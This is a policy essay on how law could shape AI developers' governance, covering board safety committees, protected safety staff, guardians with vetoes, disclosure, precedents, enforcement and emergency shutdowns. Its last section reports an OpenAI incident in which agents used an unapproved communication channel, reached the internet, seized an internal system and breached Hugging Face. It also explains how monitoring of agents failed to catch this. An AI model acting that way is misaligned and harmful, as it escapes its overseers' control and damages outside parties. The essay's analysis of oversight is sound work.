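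Suppose a law fines any company 3 units for racing. Against a restrained rival, racing then yields 7, while holding back yields 8. Against a rival that races, racing yields 3, while holding back yields 4. Any fine above 2 makes holding back the better choice whatever the other company does. Alder could sensibly lobby for this law while refusing to hold back without it.

Companies that compete year after year can sometimes hold back without a law. Suppose Alder and Birch each promise to hold back until the other races, and to race forever after that. A company that breaks the promise gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. If it values each year half as much as the year before, the later losses equal the gain, so a more patient company would keep its promise. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and training runs inside data centres are hard to observe.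 The threat of later racing would also do little to deter a company that expected a short lead to become permanent.

A third developer, Cedar, that is not covered by the law would weaken it. If Cedar takes 1 unit of profit from each of the two restrained companies, Alder and Birch still earn 7 each and have reason to support the law. If Cedar takes 3 from each, they earn 5 each, less than the 6 they would get from an open race, and will probably want the law repealed. The public may still be safer with two careful companies out of three, unless Cedar is the most careless and now has most of the customers.

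Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, compares competition under weak rules to a badly refereed football match, where even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, also worries about Cedar's position. He expects some small jurisdictions to attract AI companies by offering to shield their investors and managers from liability, and he wants the richer democracies to act together against this.

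The fine in the example punishes racing, whereas a law requiring insulated boards would only change who decides whether to race. A guardian at Alder who expects Birch to race still faces a choice between 4 and 6, and may decide that a weakened Alder would help nobody. Requiring guardians at every company helps only if they give weight to public harm, which the table leaves out, and expect guardians at rival companies to do the same.

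### Four designs

Proposals differ in how much they would intervene in a company. A law could require a board committee, protect the staff who test models, create guardians who can block decisions, or only make companies disclose how they govern themselves.

#### A board safety committee

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts from universities, AI labs or private companies. The committee would track the company's risks, recommend compliance rules to the full board and require regular audits.

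The proposal doesn't change who elects these directors, so a founder with most of the votes could choose all three and drop anyone who objected too often. Fan and Nguyen even suggest that the website of the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' own trade body, might list the candidates. The proposal also doesn't mention a power to stop a release. It would guarantee that three qualified people look at safety, which has some value, but it would not insulate them from anyone.

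Such people could be hard to find, since many who understand frontier models work for a developer or own shares in one. Strine thinks American boards already value independence too much relative to knowledge of the industry. At 65% of the companies in the S&P 500 index, the chief executive is the only director who doesn't count as independent.

If Delaware required a safety committee, a startup could also escape the rule by reincorporating in Texas or Nevada. In the United States, the law of the state where a company incorporates generally governs its internal affairs, wherever it does business. A federal law, or a state law covering every developer that sells in the state, would be harder to avoid. Either law would also need to cover more than startups to include Google and Meta.

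#### Safety staff who report past the chief executive

In 2024, Caputo proposed independent safety teams as a way for companies to regulate themselves, but a legislature could require the main parts of his plan: protected jobs, separate funding and direct access to the board.

Two disputes at OpenAI suggest what such a requirement might change. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, recounts that in June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to notify the authorities. Its leaders deactivated the account instead, because the case did not meet their internal threshold. The account's owner carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs allege that the company refused its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch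 before a competitor.

In both accounts the safety staff gave advice and executives made the decision. A direct line to the board would have let directors intervene, though they might have agreed with the executives.

A chief executive who cannot dismiss safety staff can still keep them out of meetings, deny them computing power for their tests or move the important models to another team. A statute would therefore have to guarantee the staff's access to models and computing power as well as their jobs. Caputo thinks companies would need outside regulation even if they had protected safety teams.

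#### Guardians with a veto

A stronger law would require a body that investors do not appoint and let it block certain decisions. Companies can already create such a body voluntarily. Weiss points out that Delaware allows veto rights in a company's charter, and that section 122(18), a recent addition to its corporate code, lets a company promise its stockholders by contract not to take certain steps without the consent of a named person or body.

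Legislators would first need to list the decisions that the guardians could block. The OpenAI Foundation can refuse certain major transactions and a change to the company's public benefit, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release. Fried and Reiter examined Anthropic's charter in May 2026 and found that its trust had a right to five days' notice of some major transactions. They contradict themselves on whether the trust could also refuse a change to the public benefit. One of their tables lists that veto, but their text says that the trust lacks veto rights of this kind. A legal requirement would have to define each power more clearly, because guardians who are unsure whether they have a power will hesitate to use it.

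Someone also has to choose the first guardians. Anthropic chose its own, and serving trustees consult the company about their successors. If a law let every developer choose its own guardians, companies reluctant to have them would probably look for people unlikely to oppose the company. Letting a government agency choose would solve that problem but give politicians influence over which models a company releases. As a compromise, the company could nominate candidates and a regulator could reject those with financial ties or no relevant knowledge.

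Companies could satisfy such a law on paper in other ways. One of the seats the trust fills on Anthropic's board was vacant for months in 2026, so the trust's appointees lost their majority. At OpenAI, nearly the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's, so the directors mostly supervise themselves. A statute could set a deadline for filling vacancies and limit how many people may sit on both boards.

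#### Disclosure alone

The lightest requirement would make a company describe its governance structure publicly without requiring it to change that structure. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that US securities law regulates the accuracy of what companies say about their AI governance, but not the governance itself. The law prohibits a company from falsely claiming to have a safety committee, for example, but does not require it to have one.

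Companies can also comply while saying very little. According to the same presentation, Meta's entire AI risk factor for 2025 was one sentence saying its AI initiatives might not succeed. Microsoft publishes a detailed annual report on its AI safeguards, but voluntarily and outside the filings its top executives must certify.

Courts tend to dismiss suits over vague boasts but allow suits over claims that can be checked. When investors sued over statements about Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors, the judge allowed a challenge to statements that the cars operated with no human in the loop, because remote staff had intervened every four or five miles, but dismissed challenges to the phrase "fully autonomous". A disclosure law for AI developers should therefore ask for countable facts, such as how often a safety committee met, how often it asked for a delay and how often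 managers refused.

| Design | What the law would require | Who would check | How a company could hollow it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Three independent experts on the board, with regular audits | Auditors, and stockholders who sue | Choose loyal members, ignore their advice, or reincorporate elsewhere |
| Protected safety staff | Approval of appointments by the board, job protection, separate funds | The board, and ideally a regulator | Withhold models and computing power, or move work to other teams |
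| Guardians with a veto | A body that investors don't appoint, with listed powers | A court, regulator or attorney general | Pick agreeable guardians, leave seats empty, or keep an investor override |
| Disclosure alone | A public account of who decides what | Securities regulators, and investors who sue | Publish vague statements |

### What earlier mandates achieved

Governments have regulated the structure of boards before, with mixed results. Fan and Nguyen cite a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule as their precedent, but the passages they quote mostly require listed companies to report on their committees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a firmer precedent. Under the Act, stock exchanges must require listed companies to have an audit committee made up only of independent directors, and that committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor.

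Independent directors can have all the formal powers they need and still fail to ask managers the necessary questions. Congress passed the act after the energy company Enron collapsed, but Enron already had an audit committee of outside directors. In one of the schemes they missed, which Strine explains, Enron created separate entities to protect it against losses if its share price fell. It funded them almost entirely with its own stock, so the protection would lose its value when Enron needed it. Strine thinks the directors would have seen this if they had asked managers to explain the arrangement step by step.

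Research on audit committees since then doesn't settle whether the mandate worked. *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (April Klein, 2002) found less manipulation of reported earnings at US companies with more independent audit committees, but little support for requiring every member to be independent. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Roberta Romano, 2005) reviewed the wider research and concluded that most of it did not support the claim that fully independent committees reduce accounting wrongdoing.

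Banking is a closer parallel to AI safety, because bank failures also hurt outsiders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large listed bank holding companies to set up board risk committees. Federal Reserve rules also require the largest to have a chief risk officer who reports to both that committee and the chief executive. Caputo proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored US bank holding companies on the independence and standing of their risk managers. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had taken less risk and had fewer bad loans during it. But these banks had chosen their own arrangements, so cautious banks may simply have hired stronger risk managers. Silicon Valley Bank shows that a mandate can achieve little by itself. It had a risk committee but went without a chief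 risk officer for about eight months in 2022, and it failed the following March.

The closest thing to a legal requirement for guardians is in defence contracting. A US company with a foreign owner must usually shield its work from that owner before it can handle classified information. Under a proxy agreement, one of the stricter arrangements, the owner hands its votes to security-cleared US citizens approved by the Defense Department. They run the company almost as if they owned it, though the owner keeps a say over a few matters, such as a merger or the sale of the business.

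This shows that the law can separate ownership from control without driving away all investors. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the Defense Department could not ensure that its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient. The proxies also have an easier job than a guardian at an AI company would. They mainly have to keep secrets from one known owner, and the government can withdraw the company's clearance if they fail. A guardian would have to judge whether a new model would be good for humanity, and the developer might have millions of customers besides the government.

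None of these precedents shows that a mandated board structure reliably changes what a company does. Evidence from banks suggests that the standing of the people who monitor risk every day may matter at least as much as the board's composition.

### What current law already asks

Delaware law comes close to requiring some companies to have a safety committee. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), stockholders of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sued after its contaminated products killed three people. They alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court, in an opinion by Strine, let the case proceed because directors must at least try to monitor the risks most central to the business.

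*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that harm to users is becoming this kind of risk for technology companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager, and a board can't dismiss such verdicts as ordinary business trouble. But the duty only requires directors to pay attention, so a board that discusses a danger and releases the model anyway has probably met it.

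California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses governance more directly. Its full requirements apply only to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices for making sure staff follow it. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and update their directors and officers on those reports at least every quarter. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

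SB 53 therefore requires that information reach the board but doesn't change who sits on it. A company could comply by writing that its chief executive makes every safety decision. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise centres on published safety plans and incident reports, not on who controls the company.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on paper. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and to give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only that chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the AI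 Act but can propose its own way of doing so.

#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, has more to say about boards than the American statutes do. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its single page commits each company to four layers of control:

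- Managers monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and make sure the models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

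This resembles Fan and Nguyen's committee combined with a weaker version of Caputo's safety office. It would be a real change for a company that had neither, and Meta and xAI have now accepted in principle that directors should hear from outside evaluators. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets no common testing method.

A legal requirement for an "independent" committee could also produce one that can resist the chief executive at some companies and one that the chief executive chose at others. At Meta and xAI, one man controls the votes that elect the directors, so committee members could be independent of the company's managers and still owe their seats to its chief executive. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints all the directors.

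No one can enforce the Accord as law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". A company that said publicly that it followed the Accord but did not might still face claims that it had misled customers or investors. The text leaves open that lawmakers might one day make the four layers compulsory, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

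The Accord would be a convenient first draft for Congress because the main companies it targets have already agreed to it. Their agreement is also a reason for caution, since companies seldom volunteer for rules that would stop them from doing what they want. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

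### Who could enforce a requirement

Rules about structure need someone outside the company who can sue to enforce them. In Delaware, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue to enforce its mission. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

The difference is very large for AI companies. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* values the Foundation's 26% of OpenAI at about $130 billion, which makes 2% worth about $10 billion. Few stockholders with a stake that large would sue to make the company less profitable, except perhaps the Foundation. At Anthropic's opening price, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares, so since the November listing a few wealthy people worried about AI could have bought enough stock to sue.

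Stockholders who sued would probably still lose. The statute protects directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved. Weiss reports that nobody appears to have ever brought such a suit in Delaware. A court might intervene if directors openly ignored the public benefit, but it would hardly ever do so because they gave it less weight than the stockholder wanted.

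Elon Musk tried a different route in *Musk v. Altman*, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable mission he had helped to fund. He withdrew his first suit, in a California state court, in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. Such a case is a poor model for general enforcement, whatever it achieves for the plaintiff, because it depends on a donor with a personal claim, enough money for years of litigation and a reason not to settle. Musk also owned a competitor, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

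#### The attorneys general and OpenAI

State attorneys general have the strongest record of enforcement so far, because OpenAI needed the agreement of those in Delaware and California to reorganise. After about a year of negotiations, Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, announced in October 2025 that she would not object. The terms OpenAI had accepted by then included the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors, the mission-only rule on safety and security, and the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI also agreed that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, would not sit on the company's board, and that it would give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

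Several features of OpenAI's structure that look like the company's own choices are therefore conditions a public official obtained. Fried and Reiter call its guardians "regulator-required". OpenAI is the only frontier developer already subject to something like a legal mandate for insulated governance, and a legislature could copy many of these conditions.

The attorneys general could not impose the same conditions on most of OpenAI's rivals. Their leverage came from charity law, which requires money given for a public purpose to keep serving that purpose. Google, Meta and Anthropic never held charitable assets of this kind. xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status without asking anyone for permission. Extending the conditions to these companies would require a new statute based on another power, such as a state's authority over products sold there.

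Such a statute should also name an enforcer with staff who understand AI. An attorney general's office handles cases ranging from consumer fraud to environmental damage, and its charities unit has little reason to employ people who can tell whether an SSC is asking the right questions. A specialised regulator could inspect minutes, interview safety staff and order a company to fill an empty seat, without having to wait for a merger or reorganisation before it could act.

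### Regulating conduct instead

Weiss thinks legislators who focus on governance structure may overlook whether it works. Guardians are most likely to help where a company doesn't depend heavily on a few investors or suppliers, where the guardians are unusually competent, and where outsiders can understand the technology. A law that applied to every developer would also impose guardians on companies where none of this is true. Those companies would lose money and talent without becoming safer. Weiss would have regulators look at who holds power in each company in practice.

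Strine would rely mainly on liability, so that a company that uses AI it doesn't understand could not plead ignorance when someone gets hurt. At first he would apply strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Later, companies might earn a defence by showing with reliable evidence that their system was safe and did better than human judgement alone.

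He would also stop companies from using subsidiaries to avoid liability. If the business that caused the harm couldn't pay, liability would pass up the chain of ownership to one that could, and finally to individual investors. Stockholders would then have a direct reason to want caution, whoever sat on the board. In the game between Alder and Birch, this would work much like the fine, because each company would expect to pay for the dangers it created.

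Liability works well for harms that happen fairly often and that a company can afford, but much less well for a catastrophe. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, victims can recover at most a twentieth of that from the company. Strine's plan to pursue the owners would let victims recover more, but it would probably meet fierce opposition, since limited liability is a main reason people buy shares. A court also can't award damages until after the accident.

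Rules that apply before release, such as compulsory tests, avoid that delay. But a regulator has to know what to test for, and developers usually learn about new dangers first. If a law only requires a company to address "unreasonable" risks, someone inside the company has to decide what is unreasonable, often within days and with a launch waiting. That decision can depend heavily on whether the person's pay or job is tied to the launch.

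The law can therefore regulate both conduct and structure. Strine himself wants boards to set up a committee for the main risks of their industry, because audit committees are overloaded and their members mostly know about finance. He also wants directors to hear employees' concerns about how a company uses its technology. But he treats these measures as aids to good management and relies on outside law to make companies care about what they learn.

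On the present evidence, legislators have a better case for protecting safety staff and their ability to report to the board than for requiring guardians at every developer. Such protection costs less, regulators can check it, and it provides information on which any rule about conduct will depend. Requiring guardians is easier to defend at the few companies whose mistakes could cause far more damage than they could ever pay for, and only if it comes with rules about conduct that also bind their competitors.

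## Whether mission-driven companies need freedom to change their structure

A law that required guardians would also have to specify when a company could change or remove them. Founders cannot know how much money they will need or what their technology will do, and OpenAI has reorganised twice since 2015. A mandate could trap a company in a structure that no longer serves its mission.

### The case for flexibility

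An unfamiliar structure gives investors and skilled staff a reason to go elsewhere. Weiss explains that venture capitalists expect most of their startups to fail and rely on a few huge successes to cover the losses. They therefore want some control over when a startup goes up for sale. If guardians hold that control instead, investors will pay less for each share or decline to invest. Founders may also put less effort into a company whose guardians could dismiss them on debatable safety grounds.

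An unusual charter can cost a startup funding even if its terms are harmless. Venture capitalists meet dozens of startups for each one they fund, and 85% of the startup charters filed in 2022 followed a single model form. Reviewing an unusual charter takes time that an investor could spend on another startup.

A mission written early may also fit later circumstances badly. In 2015 OpenAI's founders expected progress to come mainly from top researchers' ideas and less from large computers. Later arrangements treated AGI as a single event. Fortune (2024) reported that, under the licensing terms then in force, investors would not have shared in the financial benefits of AGI. If AI improves gradually, someone has to decide when AGI arrived, and billions of dollars may depend on that decision.

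Companies may find better structures by experimenting than a legislature would by writing a law. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company with more than 15,000 employees. A 45-member council chooses the board of the foundation that owns the company. Employees fill seven of the council's seats, outside bodies such as shipowners' and insurers' associations appoint 19 members, and the council elects the other 19. A law that copied the structure of OpenAI or Anthropic would prevent AI companies from adopting anything similar.

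Hwang and Lund also think legal requirements can undermine a sincere mission. In their theory, a believable purpose serves some of the functions that shareholders serve in other companies, by giving managers direction, motivating staff and letting outsiders notice when the company strays. They oppose requiring every corporation to state a purpose, because ordinary companies would adopt vague ones and sincere companies would lose a way to stand out. This argument is weaker against requiring guardians, because they can block a release whether or not having them improves the company's reputation.

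A rule designed for large companies could also burden small ones. Suppose guardians, with their lawyers and technical advisers, cost $2 million a year. That would be negligible for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but it would take a fifth of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million a year.

#### OpenAI's own version

In *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*, OpenAI (2024) argued that it needed to change its structure to raise enough money for its mission. Donors had given it $137 million in cash, and in 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By December 2024, its largest competitors were investing hundreds of billions. OpenAI said that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares and "less structural bespokeness". It also said that its existing structure did not let its board directly consider the interests of those who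 would finance the mission.

OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business, while the nonprofit hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The need for money is a good argument for simpler shares but a much weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control, because investors might have accepted that control if they could keep their profits.

Investors accepted nonprofit control of OpenAI. In May 2025 the company still wanted a new structure, partly because it could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, but it now planned to leave the nonprofit in charge. When the reorganisation closed that October, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that it gave the company the ability to "keep pushing the frontier". OpenAI could evidently raise money with the nonprofit in charge, though perhaps on slightly worse terms than it would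 have got without it.

### Whether guardians drive away money and staff

Weiss cites a 2021 study by Michael Dorff and colleagues, who counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019. Venture capitalists made about 50,000 investments in the same period.

PBCs were rare, but that doesn't mean investors avoided them. Investors treated PBCs like any other company if PBCs also made up about 1.4% of the startups looking for money, but probably held the form against them if the share was 5%. The count also started from zero in 2013, when Delaware created the form. According to Weiss, the usual explanation for PBCs' rarity is legal uncertainty, because courts have decided too few cases for directors to know how far the law protects them when they favour the public. Most PBCs have no guardians, so even proof that investors penalise the form would be little evidence of how much insulated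 governance deters them.

Weiss infers the other costs from how venture capital works, without measuring them. Some arise because guardians are unusual, and a general rule would reduce these. If every large developer needed guardians, lawyers would write standard documents for the arrangement and investors would learn to read them. No covered developer would lose an investor to a covered rival just because it had guardians. But investors would still have less control than they want, and could take their money to another industry or to a country without the rule.

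There is even less evidence about staff. Employees may prefer a company whose shares have no profit cap, or demand higher salaries from one whose shares do. But Hwang and Lund argue that companies with a convincing mission may be able to recruit good people for less. OpenAI's experience fits both views. Most of its employees threatened to leave when the guardians dismissed Altman, and many safety researchers left after the guardians lost the dispute.

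#### Companies that raised money anyway

In Denmark, companies insulated from investors have still grown large. According to Hwang and Lund, the country has roughly 1,400 enterprise foundations, nonprofits that control businesses. Companies with such owners make up more than 70% of the Danish stock market's value and do about half of the country's research and development. Much of that comes from Novo Nordisk, whose foundation wants profits as much as other shareholders do. Denmark therefore shows that investors will buy shares without control, but not that they will accept a controlling owner who may turn down profits.

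Anthropic is closer to the case in dispute. It raised $30 billion from private investors in February 2026 with its trust in place, and another $81.3 billion when it listed in November. The offer price was $83 a share, according to a Financial Times headline on CLS Blue Sky Blog, and trading opened at $111.50. Buyers therefore paid about a third more than the offer price for shares that carry little power over Anthropic's board.

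The trust may still have lowered the share price, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it. The investor override may also have reassured buyers. Weiss would add that Anthropic is exceptional, because its early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the industry norm and investors will overlook unusual terms for a chance to back famous founders. An ordinary startup could not count on investors to accept such terms.

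But a law aimed at frontier developers would not cover ordinary startups. Any company that can raise the billions needed to train a leading model already has unusual appeal to investors, so Anthropic is a better guide to these companies than the median startup is. A newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google is a harder case. It would need just as much money but have less bargaining power with investors, and a costly rule could protect the incumbents from competition.

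### Whether profit caps are worth requiring

Investors in OpenAI, including SoftBank, reportedly focused their demands on its profit cap. Weiss doubts that such caps do much for safety, partly because many AI investors make money in ways other than profit on their shares. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023, and many of these investors want strategic benefits that a profit cap does not limit.

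Since 2024, large technology companies have also hired startups' employees and licensed their technology instead of buying the startups, which use the fees to repay their investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly made such deals with Adept, Character.AI and Inflection, respectively. Individuals can also profit indirectly. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did or discussed business with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the fusion company Helion.

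A cap can also make its holder more averse to financial risk, because the holder bears losses but gains nothing above the cap. In Weiss's example, two people each own half of a startup worth $100 million, and either can veto a new safety feature. The feature is equally likely to raise the startup's value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or to lower it to $90 million because of its cost. On average the startup gains $5 million, so an owner without a cap would expect to gain $2.5 million. The table gives the result for an owner with a cap.

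| Cap on the owner's payout | Expected payout without the feature | Expected payout with the feature | The owner's financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | Indifferent |
| $50 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | Against the feature |
| $500 million | $50 million | $52.5 million | For the feature |

The $50 million cap leads the owner to oppose a feature that would help both the company and the public. The $500 million cap is too high to affect the decision. With the $5 million cap, the owner has no financial reason to care, so even a slight concern for other people would be enough for the owner to support the feature.

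But Weiss's feature makes the company's value less certain, while many safety measures make it more certain. Suppose the startup has a 90% chance of being worth $110 million and a 10% chance of an accident that leaves it worth $10 million. A safety measure would prevent the accident but leave the company worth $98 million instead of $110 million. An uncapped owner of half the company expects $50 million without the measure and $49 million with it, and so opposes it. An owner of half the company whose return is capped at $50 million expects $45.5 million without it and $49 million with it, and so supports it. Aversion to financial risk can therefore make an owner more careful about accidents.

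A legislator concerned with safety would still have little reason to require caps on investors' returns. The right level depends on what the company turns out to be worth, which nobody knows in advance. OpenAI's cap was mainly meant to share the profits of AGI, and a tax could do that at every company. A law could require guardians without capping returns, which was the part of OpenAI's old structure that investors most disliked.

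### Changing the means or dropping the constraint

A company may need great freedom to change its legal form, share classes and board size, because these are how it funds and organises its work. That does not mean it needs the freedom to remove a safeguard under which people with no stake in the profits can refuse an unsafe step, and those who would profit from the step cannot overrule or replace them.

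The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) similarly argued that OpenAI is trying to build AGI but that this is not its mission. If that is right, a change that helps OpenAI build AGI faster does not automatically serve the mission, and the company has to explain how it would.

Rewording a mission can blur the distinction between a company's goal and how it pursues that goal. In 2015 OpenAI promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped those words when it rephrased its mission in 2019, and it maintains that both versions serve the same goal. But the deleted words described how OpenAI would pursue the goal, and they were the part that limited its investors.

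The table applies the distinction to five changes at leading developers.

| Change | What the company gained | What happened to the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Money from investors, with capped profits | The nonprofit kept full control |
| xAI, May 2024 | No more annual public-benefit reports | There was none to drop, since Musk already had control |
| OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Ordinary shares | The nonprofit would have lost control |
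| OpenAI, October 2025 | Ordinary shares | The nonprofit kept control, but the mission takes priority only on safety and security |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Money from public investors | The trust survived, but the founders gained most of the general vote |

OpenAI's rejected plan and its final structure both included ordinary shares, so the company could meet its stated need without removing the constraint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned that under the rejected plan a rich nonprofit busy with good works elsewhere would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", even though the PBC's decisions on pricing and safety would still affect the original mission.

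The OpenAI Foundation's constraint on the company could weaken gradually under the final structure, even without any change to the charter. Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance and Role of Foundations* reports that Mark Ørberg and Ofer Eldar think the structure increasingly resembles a European enterprise foundation, which spends its share of the profits on charity. If the foundation's directors came to see themselves mainly as donors, they might become less willing to delay a product.

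### Rules that could adapt

#### Size thresholds

A size threshold would exempt small companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. This approach especially suits governance, because a company has one board no matter how many models it trains. California's SB 53 already uses a revenue threshold, but a company can spend billions on training before it sells anything, so a law on guardians should count spending as well as revenue. It should also combine the figures for affiliated companies, so that a developer can't avoid the rule by splitting in two.

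By the time a company crosses the threshold, its investors have paid for votes that the law would take away. Legislators could reduce this unfairness by setting the threshold well in advance, so that early investors can allow for it in the price they pay, and by giving the company perhaps two years to comply.

Emilie Aguirre, a legal scholar whose work Hwang and Lund discuss, has proposed requiring benefit corporations that go public or pass a certain size to add representatives of employees, customers or other stakeholders to their boards. Hwang and Lund would keep such seats voluntary, and they doubt that even a majority of such directors could withstand coordinated pressure from shareholders. If they are right about that pressure, a rule like Aguirre's would also need to protect the new directors from removal.

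#### A choice of approved structures

Legislators could let a company choose among a nonprofit parent, a trust and a council like the one at Det Norske Veritas. This would leave room for experiment, but reluctant companies would pick the weakest option. The food company Danone illustrates the danger of a weak option. It adopted a French legal form that required it to write social and environmental goals into its bylaws, set up a committee to monitor them and have an outsider verify its progress. It also capped the votes any one shareholder could cast. In 2021 an activist hedge fund with a small stake nevertheless campaigned against Danone's chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, who stepped down. His successor put more emphasis on profit.

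Danone's committee could monitor the mission but did not choose the chief executive. Every structure on an approved list should therefore have to pass the same test, such as whether investors can replace the people who make safety decisions.

The argument for experiment also depends on better structures succeeding. Lund and Pollman observe in *The Duality of Corporate Purpose* that shareholders and capital markets can reshape a company's purpose despite protective structures. Without intervention, the market may favour the structures that raise the most money. Legislators would need detailed disclosure to learn which structures protect the public.

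#### Changes with outside consent

A company could be free to change how it pursues its mission but need outside approval, such as from a regulator or court with no financial stake in the decision, to weaken the constraint that protects that mission. Letting investors override the constraint also makes a structure flexible, but they may profit from removing it.

OpenAI's negotiations with the attorneys general are the best test of this remedy so far. Not for Private Gain pointed out after the settlement that OpenAI's first proposal had left the nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety or security. The attorneys general allowed ordinary shares but insisted on the nonprofit's control, which separated the two kinds of change fairly well without cutting OpenAI off from investors.

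The negotiations also took about a year, which is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months. A statute could shorten such negotiations by listing the changes that need consent and treating the regulator's silence as approval after, say, 90 days. A short deadline would help the public only if the regulator had enough staff to read the proposal in time. Otherwise a company could win approval by submitting a complicated plan during a busy month.

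#### Expiry dates

A law that expires after a fixed period would force legislators to review it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a related strategy for AI policy in general, which is to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate competently later. For guardians, this might mean starting with disclosure and hiring expert regulators before requiring any particular board.

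Waiting, however, makes guardians harder to introduce. Each funding round gives votes to more people who would have reason to oppose them, and a listing can lock in founders' control, as Anthropic's did. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to comply as little as possible until it arrives. They then need only prevent a new vote, which is usually easier than winning one.

Hwang and Lund cite research finding that the benefits of giving founders extra votes decline as a company ages, which is a good argument for putting an end date on founders' special shares. The reason for having guardians does not weaken with age, because an older AI company will probably have more dangerous models than it started with. Legislators could instead let the details, including the list of approved structures and the size threshold, expire after five years, and keep the basic requirement in force until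 they repeal it.

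## How an emergency shutdown works and where it fails

Guardians, executives and officials can order a shutdown, but other people have to make it work. Someone must detect that a model is causing harm, decide to stop it, stop it, confirm that no copy is still running and later decide whether to restart it. Three incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested parts of this sequence. In each, the company took longer to notice the problem or decide what to do about it than to switch anything off.

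### Detecting a problem

Developers rely mostly on automated monitoring. Security tools watch the company's network for unusual activity, while other AI models read what an agent writes as it works, including its step-by-step reasoning. Either can alert staff. Monitoring fails if nobody has turned it on for the system in question, if staff dismiss an alert, or if two teams each hold half of the evidence.

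All three failures preceded the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was communicating through an unapproved channel and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a test of models' hacking abilities. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on July 4, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed testing on July 7, but the leaders handling the problem did not know about the channel their colleagues had noticed in May.

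The agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents on July 20 began only after another internal alert on July 19.

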